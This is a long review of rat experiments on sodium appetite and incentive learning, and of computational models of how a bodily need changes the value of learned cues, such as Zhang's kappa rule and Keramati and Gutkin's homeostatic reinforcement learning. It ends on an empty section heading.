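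*George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes an experiment that Krieckhaus and Wolf published in 1968. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. Three groups received solutions of different sodium salts, and the others received potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. Krieckhaus and Wolf then depleted the rats of sodium, let them drink as much water as they wanted, and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned sodium pressed two to three times as often as the others. Rats that had earned ordinary salt but were not short of sodium showed no such increase.

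Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain because of its relevance to future AI, argues in the essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* that a later experiment makes it less likely that the rats remembered which action had produced salt. In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats access to salt water and plain water in the same chamber. Some rats had to press a lever to get the salt water, but could get plain water at other times without pressing. For the rest, the arrangement was reversed. When the rats were later short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often.

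Even so, rats pressed the lever more if they were short of sodium, and more if they had tasted more salt water in the chamber. Byrnes suggests that the chamber made them expect salt, which excited them enough to try whatever came to mind, including pressing the lever. If so, the rats in the 1968 experiment may have been responding to a Pavlovian cue, as Robinson and Berridge's rats were.

Flavors can work as cues for salt too. Fudim gave rats an almond or banana flavor together with salt, and the rats drank more of that flavor once they were short of sodium. Zhang and colleagues point out that rats in such experiments chose the flavor even when it came without salt, and before they had tasted any salt while short of sodium. Coldwell and Tordoff found that rats with enough sodium ate more of an unsalted food than a salted one. When these rats later ran short of sodium, they preferred the flavor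 that had come with the salted food.

Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, used places as cues. Thirsty rats drank a salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. With the drinks gone, rats that were short of sodium spent more time in the salt compartment, while the others spent more time in the water compartment.

Stouffer (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, describes experiments with this design, the first of which used four groups of twelve rats. Rats that had drunk only water in both compartments showed no preference when they were short of sodium, so the shortage alone did not make either place attractive. Among the rats that had learned which compartment had the salt, those with a stronger salt appetite tended to spend longer in that compartment.

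In a second experiment, Stouffer reversed the need states of two groups of ten rats. The rats now short of sodium for the first time preferred the salt compartment, and those that had recovered preferred the water compartment. These preferences lasted only the first ten minutes of a 20-minute test, perhaps because the rats had found nothing to drink.

Stouffer's rats drank nearly as much of the mild salt solution as of water during training, so they had no strong dislike to overcome. Robinson and Berridge added evidence that a need can reverse a strong aversion. They also argue that earlier experiments left open whether the cues had become attractive in themselves or only signalled where the animals might find relief. Their rats gnawed at the metal cue even though the salt had always come through a tube in their mouths, which looks more like attraction to the cue than a search for salt.

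### How well the result holds up

The experiment used only twelve rats, all females of one strain in one laboratory, and Robinson and Berridge do not describe a group that received dummy injections. But they compared each rat's behavior before and after the injections, and nearly all of the rats changed in the same direction. The change was also large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

No other laboratory appears to have published an exact repeat, but Chang and Smith (2018), in *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)*, report a similar result from Dartmouth College. Their 19 male rats learned to find a 3% salt solution in one compartment and a 3% sucrose solution in another. The compartments had different wall patterns, and the drinks had different flavors. Chang and Smith then gave the rats injections that made them short of sodium, and offered them the flavored drinks without any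 salt or sucrose. Compared with an identical test before the injections, the rats spent more time in the salt compartment and less in the sucrose compartment.

The rats at Dartmouth had drunk the 3% solution voluntarily, although they preferred sucrose. The experiment therefore does not test whether a new need can overcome strong disgust, but it supports the claim that such a need can immediately change how rats respond to a cue.

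The same team found that turning off neurons in the ventral pallidum with light made salt-depleted rats less likely to seek out the salt compartment, but did not reduce how much salt they drank when it was available. This is stronger evidence than Fos that the ventral pallidum helps a cue attract an animal, and it suggests that seeking salt and drinking it depend on partly different brain circuits.

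Learning to approach and nibble the sucrose lever may also have made it easier for the rats to treat the salt lever the same way. Nine of the twelve had already taken part in a test in which a fourth lever predicted sucrose pellets. Robinson and Berridge accept that this experience could have helped. It could explain why the rats nibbled the salt lever instead of searching the chamber, but not why they ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

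The experiment had no control lever that predicted an unpleasant taste other than salt, such as a bitter one, so it cannot rule out that sodium shortage makes rats approach a cue for any strong taste. In the 1968 experiment, however, rats that had earned potassium chloride or calcium chloride pressed no more than rats that had earned water, so the effect of the shortage seems to be specific to sodium.

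### Whether the rats could have learned earlier that salt helps

Byrnes raises another possibility, that the rats had learned from experience that salt is good when sodium is low. They may have been slightly short of sodium now and then as they grew up, and their food may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have applied what they learned to a much stronger salt solution. Byrnes considers this worth checking but thinks it more likely that the rats learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem made the expectation of salt motivating once sodium was low. The timing would have helped them learn the link between lever and taste, because the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as it withdrew.

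Some evidence suggests that early experience affects salt appetite. Weisinger and Woods (1971), in *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite*, found that aldosterone made ordinary rats drink more salt water. It didn't do this in rats that had always had salt water in their cages, unless they first spent some time without it. Weisinger and Woods proposed that young rats learn to connect high aldosterone with drinking salt when their sodium is low. But the hormone slightly raised the sodium in their rats' blood, whereas furosemide makes rats lose sodium, so rats that have always had salt water might still seek salt when they are short of sodium.

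Other findings suggest that rats need little or no practice. *Salt appetite consequent on sodium depletion in the suckling rat pup* reports that sodium-depleted pups drink a 3% salt solution more eagerly even before weaning, although their ability to choose between salt and water continues to develop between about 17 and 24 days of age. Spector describes an experiment by Handal in which sodium-depleted adult rats began licking salt solutions vigorously within seconds of their first taste. They did the same with sodium bicarbonate, but hardly licked potassium chloride or calcium chloride. Spector accepts that the rats must have tasted some salt in their food, but considers it safe to assume they had never used salt to recover from a shortage.

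Even if Byrnes's alternative is right, what the rat had learned about the lever does not explain the result on its own. A rat that had learned to value salt during a mild shortage would still never have seen this lever while it needed salt, and every squirt that followed the lever had been disgusting. To approach the lever the first time it appeared during a shortage, the rat had to combine its expectation of salt with its present need. It is still uncertain how much of the rat's response to that need is present from birth and how much comes from early experience.

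## Formal models of how need and learning combine

The rats that ran to the salt lever had learned what the lever predicted while they had plenty of sodium, and they used that knowledge once they were short of sodium. A formal model of this behavior has to specify where the need enters the calculation. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the need adjusts the value of a remembered reward when the animal meets a cue. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses the need to define reward itself, so that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

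### Adjusting a learned value

Zhang and colleagues start from learning by prediction error, which computer scientists call *temporal-difference learning*. They add a number, κ (kappa), for the animal's bodily state. It is always positive, and it is above 1 when the animal has a need and below 1 when it has had enough. When the animal meets a cue, κ changes the learned reward value r in one of two ways:

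multiplicative rule: adjusted value = κ × r

additive rule: adjusted value = r + log κ

The logarithm is natural. Because log 1 = 0, both rules leave r unchanged when κ = 1, and the model becomes ordinary temporal-difference learning.

For most needs, Zhang and colleagues multiply a cue's learned value by κ. If a food cue has a learned value of 4, a κ of 2 raises it to 8 in a hungry rat, and a κ of 0.25 lowers it to 1 after a meal. But a positive multiplier cannot make a negative value positive, so multiplication alone cannot account for the salt lever.

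In their simulation, a cue for an unpleasantly salty taste acquires a negative value that approaches −1.3 over t steps of training:

value = −1.3 × (1 − e^(−t/3))

After ten steps the value is about −1.25. The simulated animal then develops a need for salt, which raises κ to 5. Multiplying the value by κ gives about −6.3, so the animal would avoid the cue even more strongly. Adding log κ, about 1.61, gives about 0.36, so the cue becomes mildly attractive. With κ at 2, the additive rule raises the value only to −0.56, and the animal would still avoid the cue. The value crosses zero when κ reaches about 3.5.

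A negative multiplier would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference too. Suppose three salt solutions, from weakest to strongest, have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 makes the strongest the best. Adding 3.5 gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so all three become attractive and the weakest is still the best. Zhang and colleagues argue that real reversals are more like addition, in that the best of a bad group often remains the best.

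Under either rule, the learned value stays the same. The animal can keep one learned value per cue, which κ adjusts for the need of the moment, instead of overwriting its values whenever it gets hungry and restoring them after every meal. A cue can also become more motivating without any change in how much the animal expects to enjoy the reward, which is why Zhang and colleagues can describe addiction as a lasting rise in κ for drug cues.

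Each need has its own κ, so a shortage of sodium strengthens cues for salt but not cues for sugar. Zhang and colleagues leave open how the brain matches each κ to the right cues, and how the immediate change relates to what the animal learns once it tastes the salt. They also give no formula for calculating κ from, say, the amount of sodium an animal has lost.

### Recordings from the ventral pallidum

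Zhang and colleagues support the model with recordings from the ventral pallidum. Rats learned that one tone came before a very strong salt solution, another came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. At first, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. After overnight sodium depletion, the neurons responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt in that state. The responses to the other two tones did not increase.

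These recordings support an immediate adjustment, but they don't show which of the two rules is correct. A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so it doesn't directly show whether a cue's value is negative. Zhang and colleagues accept that multiplication might be enough if the salt cue's value was close to zero, rather than negative, before the depletion. The behavior of Robinson and Berridge's rats is better evidence for a change of sign, because the rats turned away from the lever before the depletion and ran to it afterward.

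The evidence for multiplication comes mainly from experiments with amphetamine, a drug that activates the dopamine system and, in the model, raises κ. Rats learned that a first cue came before a second cue, and that the second came before sugar. In the model, κ multiplies only the reward that immediately follows a cue. The rest of the cue's value is the discounted value of what comes later, which κ does not change. If the sugar is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, raising κ from 1 to 2 doubles the second cue's value from 10 to 20 but leaves the first cue's value at 9.

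Without amphetamine, neurons in the ventral pallidum tended to respond most to the first cue. With the drug, their responses shifted toward the second cue the first time it appeared, without further training. This is evidence for κ only if the second cue motivates rats more than the first. It probably does, because the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the second cue.

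In another experiment, amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens made rats press harder for sugar, but only during a sugar cue that lasted about 30 seconds. If the rats had worked out by planning that sugar was now worth more, they would have had reason to keep pressing after the cue ended. The effect therefore fits an adjustment that depends on the cue's presence, at least when a drug rather than a bodily need causes it.

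### One rule with several attributes

Smith and Read (2018) object in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* that it is arbitrary to multiply in some cases and add in others. A brain that used both rules would also need a way to tell which to apply.

Their alternative uses only multiplication, but it divides an outcome into attributes and gives each its own weight. For a salt solution, the formula is:

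adjusted value = κ_Na × r_Na + κ_h × r_h

The first term represents the sodium the solution supplies. The second represents the harm the solution could do by making the blood too salty, although Smith and Read suggest it could also represent dehydration or an inborn disgust at strong salt.

In their example, a moderate solution scores 0.5 for sodium and 0 for harm, and a strong solution scores 1 for sodium and −1 for harm. They keep the weight on harm (κ_h) at 2 and vary the weight on sodium.

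| Weight on sodium (κ_Na) | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much sodium) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 (shortage) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 (severe shortage) | 1.5 | 1 |

The strong solution changes from repellent to attractive but never becomes more attractive than the moderate one. The rat may still drink it, because each term also depends on whether a cue for the solution is present. If nothing signals the moderate solution, its attraction is zero. Smith and Read get the same pattern from a version in which separate approach and avoidance systems evaluate the salt.

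With these numbers, the strong solution becomes attractive when κ_Na passes 2, but it becomes more attractive than the moderate one when κ_Na passes 4. Rats have not shown that second reversal. Smith and Read reply that a living body probably cannot reach such an extreme need. The example shows that multiplication could be enough, but the numbers are invented, so it is not evidence that the brain works this way.

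Better evidence comes from the mice in which one group of neurons made salt attractive and another made its bad taste tolerable. This is roughly the division Smith and Read propose, but it suggests that a sodium shortage also lowers the weight on the bad taste, and they hold that weight constant.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin represent the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as temperature, glucose or water. The set points define a target in the same space. The *drive function* D measures how far the body is from that target:

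D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

reward = drive before − drive after

If n is 4, m is 2 and the animal has only one need, the drive is the square of the deficit. The reward for drinking two units of water then depends on how thirsty the animal is.

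| Deficit before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At the set point, the same drink is a punishment because it takes the body past its target.

More generally, an intake of K at a deficit of d earns a reward of 2dK − K². When the deficit is much larger than the intake, the K² term hardly matters, and the reward is roughly proportional to need times amount. Keramati and Gutkin point out that multiplicative models approximate theirs in this case.

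The models' predictions differ when an outcome is large compared with the need. In a simple multiplicative model, reward keeps rising with the size of the drink. If reward is instead the drop in the squared deficit, an animal with a deficit of 4 units gets rewards of 12, 16, 12 and 0 from drinks of 2, 4, 6 and 8 units. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing whether animals show such a peak.

The curved drive function also makes caution more rewarding. At a deficit of 4, a guaranteed drink of 2 units gives a reward of 12. An even chance of 4 units or nothing supplies the same amount on average, but the reward is either 16 or 0, which averages 8.

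One need can also reduce the reward from satisfying another. Suppose an animal with a water deficit of 4 also has a food deficit of 10. Two units of water now give a reward of only about 1.2 instead of 12, because hunger accounts for almost all of the animal's distance from the target. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behavior and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

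These properties hold when n > m > 1. Keramati and Gutkin chose that condition to fit known behavior, so the model's match with that behavior is weaker evidence than successful predictions would be.

### Why maximizing reward keeps the body stable

The main result of Keramati and Gutkin is a proof that an animal seeking the most discounted reward will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points. Suppose the animal starts with a drive of D₀, has drives of D₁, D₂ and so on after each step, and ends at its set point, where the drive is zero. Its total discounted reward is:

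(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

The first step subtracts D₁, and the second adds back γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, the two terms with D₂ leave −(1 − γ)γD₂. The total is therefore:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting drive, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum in the second pair of brackets. That sum is all of its later drive, with more distant moments weighted less.

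For example, take an animal with a deficit of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, and compare two routes to the set point:

- On the direct route, the deficit goes from 10 to 4 to 0 and stays there. The later drives are 16, 0 and 0, and the total reward is 100 − 0.1 × 16 = 98.4.
- On the detour, the deficit goes from 10 to 12 to 8 to 0. The later drives are 144, 64 and 0, and the total reward is 100 − 0.1 × (144 + 0.9 × 64) = 79.8.

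Without discounting, the animal earns exactly 100 on either route, because the reward for repairing a deficit cancels the punishment for having made it worse. It therefore has no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin propose that this is why animals discount future rewards.

That explanation depends on their definition of reward as a change in drive. If each step instead brought a punishment equal to the current drive, an animal would prefer the direct route even without discounting, because its later drives would add up to 16 rather than 208. The proof shows that discounting is necessary if reward is a change in drive, but not that animals discount for this reason.

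The guarantee of stability is also limited. An animal that discounts steeply gives little weight to distant crises, so its best policy might be to seek quick relief now even if that causes a large deficit later. The guarantee also depends on the animal correctly estimating how each outcome will affect its body.

An agent must also find the best policy without killing itself while learning. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from the set point and could move one unit at a time. The agents moved at random at first, but a long run in the wrong direction was unlikely, and they learned from each step away from the set point that going that way was punishing. Over 1,500 steps, none got more than 61 units from the set point. Real animals can do themselves more harm in a single step, for example by eating something poisonous.

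### Findings the drive function can explain

Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals act before they have a deficit. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, animals received an injection of alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

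The simulated animals learned to warm up when the signal arrived. This moves an animal away from its set point for a while but prevents a larger departure later, so the animal loses less reward overall. Keramati and Gutkin argue that κ cannot explain this behavior, because the animal has no deficit when the signal arrives. But Zhang and colleagues designed κ to explain why reward cues attract animals, so the example mostly shows that the Zhang model has a narrower scope.

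An animal also needs to judge a drink before the water reaches its blood. Keramati and Gutkin assume that sensations in the mouth provide an estimate, written K̂, of the drink's effect on the body. The reward is the fall in drive that this estimate predicts. If the taste of saccharin leads the brain to expect calories, saccharin is rewarding although it supplies none. If water bypasses the mouth, the estimate is zero and so is the reward.

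This fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Animals soon switched to the yellow key if it delivered water to the mouth, then pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. They never switched if it sent water straight to the stomach. In related tests, animals stopped responding after the same total amount of water, whichever way they received it.

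In Keramati and Gutkin's model, therefore, reward depends on what the mouth senses, while the body's internal state determines when the animal has had enough. The experiments on stomach feeding and sham drinking suggest that this division is too sharp, since food in the stomach can reinforce behavior and water in the mouth can reduce thirst.

The model can also reproduce parts of salt appetite. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated the finding by Lee and colleagues that salt delivered to the stomach barely reduces how much salt mice then eat. Simulated mice that started with half of their sodium restored consumed about as much salt as those with the full deficit. Simulated mice with a constant salty taste in their mouths consumed less, because doing nothing came with the same taste as drinking and seemed just as useful. In recordings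 by Lee and colleagues, the taste of salt quieted the appetite neurons themselves, which suggests a more direct explanation.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) made a stronger test in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. Sodium-depleted rats prefer sodium chloride to potassium chloride, but they initially treat lithium chloride, which tastes like sodium, as equally good. The researchers fitted the model to the rats' low preference for potassium and then compared its prediction errors with dopamine recordings from the nucleus accumbens. The prediction errors and dopamine responses were both large for sodium and lithium, close to zero for potassium, and smaller in the last five of ten sodium infusions than in the first five. This match supports the model better than reproducing the rats' choice does, because the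 researchers had not fitted the model to the dopamine data, but the recordings came from only five or six rats per group.

The drive function has more trouble explaining overeating. It makes overshooting a set point as bad as falling short by the same amount, so an animal at its set point should find food unrewarding. But *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* points out that most foods are attractive even to an animal close to its optimal state. Keramati and Gutkin handle very tasty food by adding a bonus that does not depend on need. In the squared-deficit example, a bonus of 4 cancels the punishment for eating two units at the set point, which has the same effect as raising the set point by one unit. This lets the model reproduce overeating, but the bonus is not derived from the drive function.

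### What the models imply about the salt lever

In its simplest form, homeostatic reinforcement learning fails to predict the instant reversal. Suppose each squirt of salt adds two units of sodium. During training the rat has no deficit, so every squirt gives a reward of −4, and the value of the lever approaches −4. A shortage of 10 units would raise the reward for the next squirt to 36, but the stored value stays at −4 until the rat tastes salt during the shortage. With a learning rate of 0.2, one taste would then raise the value to 4. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before that first taste.

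Uchida and colleagues show that this kind of learning can be gradual. Their depleted mice at first had no preference between drinking salt water and doing nothing. They discovered the benefit of salt by chance and took about 20 attempts to learn to choose it almost every time.

The failure comes from storing only a reward value. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that stores the predicted outcome. The rat remembers that the lever signals two units of salt and calculates how much that salt would reduce its drive in its present state. The same memory gives a value of −4 when the rat has no deficit and 36 when it has a deficit of 10. This version can therefore reverse a cue's value immediately, without needing to switch between multiplication and addition.

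It does require a memory of the outcome. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) applies the distinction between model-based and model-free control to Pavlovian cues as well as actions. Smith and Read similarly propose that a cue lets the rat taste the salt again in its imagination. Even the κ model needs more than a stored value, because a value of −1.25 could belong to a salt cue or a bitter one, and the brain must know which cues κ should affect.

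Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, found a way to do this without picturing the outcome. Their simulated animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, through a separate prediction error. It then weights each value by the current need and adds them up:

total value = m_food × V_food + m_water × V_water + m_salt × V_salt + …

V_salt is the discounted amount of salt the animal expects after the cue, and m_salt is its current motivation for salt. If V_salt is 2 and m_salt is −1, the cue has a value of −2. If m_salt changes to 3, the cue's value immediately becomes 6. The animal has to know how much salt tends to follow the lever, but it doesn't have to know that a squirt of salt comes next.

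If stronger solutions have larger values of V_salt, this approach makes the most repellent solution the most attractive when m_salt changes from negative to positive. Zhang and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem. Adding a separate value for how harmful or disgusting the salt is, as Smith and Read do, could prevent it.

Millidge and colleagues suggest making m_salt proportional to the gap between the set point and the current level of sodium. A rat exactly at its set point would then be indifferent to salt. The model can explain why well-supplied rats avoid the lever only if they have slightly too much sodium, or if it includes the separate value for disgust.

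Some evidence from dopamine supports models that store separate values. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues modeled, rats ate their fill of either food pellets or sugar and then saw the levers that usually delivered the two rewards. The dopamine response to the lever for the reward they had just eaten was already smaller on the first trial, before the rats had tasted that reward again. A model with a single stored value could not produce this change.

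Evidence for separate groups of dopamine neurons is weaker. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded more to signals for juice and others to signals for banana. But Mamaligas and colleagues found that most dopamine neurons in their mice responded to both the food tone and the water tone. Millidge and colleagues also simulated a network in which each dopamine neuron carries a mixture of prediction errors, and it still learned the right values. The mouse results would fit this mixed network more easily than one with separate groups.

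All of the models that can reverse the lever's value immediately give the rat some knowledge it did not get from the lever.

| Model | What the rat learns about the lever | What it must know or do without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Additive κ rule | A negative value connected with salt | Raise κ for salt cues when sodium is low |
| Multiple attributes | The taste of the salt and its good and bad attributes | Give more weight to the sodium attribute when sodium is low |
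| Homeostatic learning with predicted outcomes | How much salt follows | Recognize that a salty taste means more sodium, and compare sodium with a set point |
| Reward Bases | The total salt to expect | Sense salt, keep a separate value for it, and compare sodium with a set point |

"Without learning" here means without learning during a sodium shortage in the experiment. As Byrnes suggested, rats might have learned some of this during mild shortages earlier in life. Duriez and colleagues assume that rats are born with an estimate of what a salty taste does for the body, because the first infusion of salt already raises dopamine in a sodium-depleted rat. In their model, experience then corrects the estimate.

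An experiment with lithium chloride could test that idea. Duriez and colleagues predict that sodium-depleted rats given only lithium chloride will drink it at first, then stop as they learn that this salty taste doesn't restore sodium. If the estimate is learned, the same experience should also weaken a rat's attraction to a salt lever the next time its sodium runs low. If κ depends only on the sodium shortage, the lever should attract the rat as much as before. The test would need careful controls because lithium chloride also makes rats ill, which alone could make them avoid anything salty.

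## When a need has to be learned about, and when it leaves a lasting trace

Robinson and Berridge's rats ran to the salt lever the first time they saw it while short of sodium. In other experiments, rats with a new need kept working for a reward as before until they had tasted it in that need state. Some needs still affect what an animal wants weeks after its body has recovered.

### Rats that did not seek sugar water when thirsty

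In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action produced sugar water and the other produced food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with a lever and chain that no longer produced anything. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not. Among rats that had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty, those whose lever had produced sugar water pressed it more than those whose lever had produced pellets. Among rats without that experience, it made no difference which reward the lever had produced.

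Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step *incentive learning*, which means learning from experience how good an outcome is in a particular need state. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) tested whether rats also require this learning when a need goes away. Before any lever training, 32 rats tried a flavored drink, half of them while thirsty and half after drinking all the water they wanted. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the test, half of each group had unlimited water. During the test, the lever produced nothing. The table shows presses as a percentage of those in the last training session.

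| First tried the drink | Tested while thirsty | Tested after unlimited water |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Rats that had only ever had the drink while thirsty kept pressing for it at their old rate when they were no longer thirsty, but rats that had also tried it when they were not thirsty pressed much less. In another experiment, 36 rats worked for two drinks, having tried one while thirsty and the other while not. Once they had plenty of water, they mainly cut back on the action for the drink they had tried when they were not thirsty. The experience had therefore changed how much they valued that drink, without making them less willing to work in general.

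The same rule holds when a need increases. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained rats to press for a drink when they had plenty of water, then made them thirsty. The rats pressed more only if they had already had the drink while thirsty. Balleine had found the same for food, both when hunger increased and when it decreased.

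These results are hard to square with Hull's theory, which predicts that more drive leads to more pressing, and with the version of Keramati and Gutkin's model in which an animal compares a predicted outcome with its present deficit. In that version, a thirsty rat that expects sugar water from a lever should work out at once that the lever is worth pressing.

However, Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that thirsty rats favored the action for sugar water without any special experience, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they used a similarly weak solution. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk while thirsty all their lives. Rats that have learned to earn sugar water and salt water while thirsty also favor the action for sugar water as soon as they are hungry. Thirsty animals eat less dry food, so those rats may already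 have been somewhat hungry when they first drank the sugar water.

### Why the last action before a reward is different

In many of these experiments, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a tray and push open a hinged flap to get the reward. In 1992 Balleine noticed that lever pressing and flap opening responded differently to a change in hunger. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but did not go on to open the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. None had yet eaten the food in their new state.

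*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews the experiments that followed. When Balleine and others removed the flap, so that the lever press was the last action before the food, the rats' pressing adjusted to their hunger immediately. They then trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for a pellet, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After the rats had eaten their fill of ordinary food, they performed the second action less but the first as much as before. Rats that had also tasted the pellets while full performed the first action less too.

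Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern when they made a reward less appealing by pairing it with illness instead of changing a need. Sixteen thirsty rats performed a two-step sequence for sugar water. Half received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately afterward. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the nausea with the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others, but not the first. In a second group of sixteen, all made ill immediately, half tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats also performed the first action less.

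This may resolve an old disagreement. Rescorla had reported that rats worked less for a food after it was paired with illness just once, without having to taste it again. But Rescorla's chambers had no flap, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last thing a rat did before reaching the food.

### The standard explanation

In *Motivational control of goal directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine attribute the difference to two processes. In the Pavlovian process, cues for a reward motivate an animal according to its present need, even if it has never experienced the reward in that state. In the instrumental process, the animal knows what its action produces and assigns a value to that outcome. A need cannot change this value directly, so the animal has to learn the new value by consuming the outcome while it has the need.

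On this view, a rat opens the flap mainly because the tray has become a Pavlovian cue for food. Balleine and Dickinson first suggested this in 1991, in a passage quoted in *Motivational States*, a set of philosophy lecture slides. They cited evidence that simply approaching a place where food arrives depends mostly on Pavlovian learning.

A third process is habit, which does not depend on the value of the outcome, so re-tasting the outcome should not affect it. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, full rats pressed less for pellets only if they had eaten some while full, and the size of this effect depended on how long they had trained. A need can still affect a well-practiced habit by making the animal more or less active in general, but other experiments with long training suggest that this effect does not favor the reward the animal needs.

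Brain damage can disrupt one of these processes without disrupting another. Balleine and colleagues describe an experiment in which damage to the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, stopped Pavlovian cues from increasing rats' lever pressing. The rats still pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. After damage to the core, the inner part, the cues still increased pressing, but the rats no longer pressed less for the food they had just eaten.

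Evidence also suggests that the brain stores the result of incentive learning. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports on rats with damage to the part of the cortex that processes taste. These rats learned the task normally. After eating their fill of one food, they cut back less than healthy rats did on working for it, but only when the test provided no food. They seem to have had trouble remembering how little they now liked the food, and receiving it during the test could make up for that.

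The experiment without a flap complicates the simplest version of this account. The same lever press produced food in both cases, but it needed incentive learning only when another action followed it. Balleine and colleagues propose that the sight of the last lever or chain before a reward becomes a Pavlovian cue, which adds to the animal's motivation to use it. They also consider a single-process explanation, in which an early action is linked only to the less noticeable features of the reward. Illness might spoil the most noticeable features first, and the others only when the rat tastes the reward again.

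### Byrnes's two routes

Byrnes's 2024 essay tries to explain both the thirsty rats and the salt lever without treating the type of conditioning as fundamental. It starts with two kinds of prediction that the brain learns from experience. The first, which corresponds roughly to learned value, is a general forecast of how well things are going, given what the animal is doing and planning. The second kind, *visceral predictions*, forecasts specific bodily events such as a salty taste or nausea. Both kinds reach the hypothalamus and brainstem, where innate circuits help determine whether the animal acts on its current idea.

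A need can then change behavior by two routes:

- **It can change the learned forecast.** A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns that the combination of thirst and sugar water is good. Later it learns that a lever produces sugar water. When it is next thirsty and has the idea of pressing, the idea brings together thirst and sugar water, the forecast is high, and the rat presses. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty has not learned to make this forecast.
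- **It can change how the innate circuits respond to a forecast.** The salt lever produced the same visceral prediction, that salt was about to arrive, whether or not the rat needed sodium. When the rat had enough sodium, the circuits made the prospect of salt unpleasant. When sodium was low, the same prediction made the rat approach.

The brain presumably also has innate circuits that make an imminent drink attractive during thirst, so Byrnes has to explain why the second route did not help the thirsty rats. Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions weaken sharply with delay, distraction and extra steps, while the general forecast can spread back through a long series of actions. Salt entered the rats' mouths as the lever withdrew, but a rat got sugar water only after pressing a lever, walking to the tray and opening the flap. By the time the rat reached the flap, the drink was close enough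 for the second route to work.

Byrnes illustrates this with Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning, Dickinson was thirsty and went to find more watermelon, feeling no nausea until the stalls were in sight. Eating the watermelon made Dickinson gag. The thought of watermelon had been appealing before then because nothing had yet corrected its learned value.

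In January 2026 Byrnes added that this was too simple. After gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy just thinking about watermelon, so some visceral predictions in people must extend further than the story suggests. Byrnes still holds that they usually extend less far than the general forecast.

The account explains the flap and the salt lever with one principle, and it does not require lever pressing to switch from one kind of learning to another when an experimenter removes a flap. But it can fit many results after the fact, which is a weakness. Byrnes concedes that differences between salt and sugar water, rather than timing, might explain why only one experiment required incentive learning, although experiments with salt apparently also show a need for it. Even the salt lever could fit the first route if the rats had learned during earlier mild shortages that salt is good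 when sodium is low.

### The salt experiment of 1983

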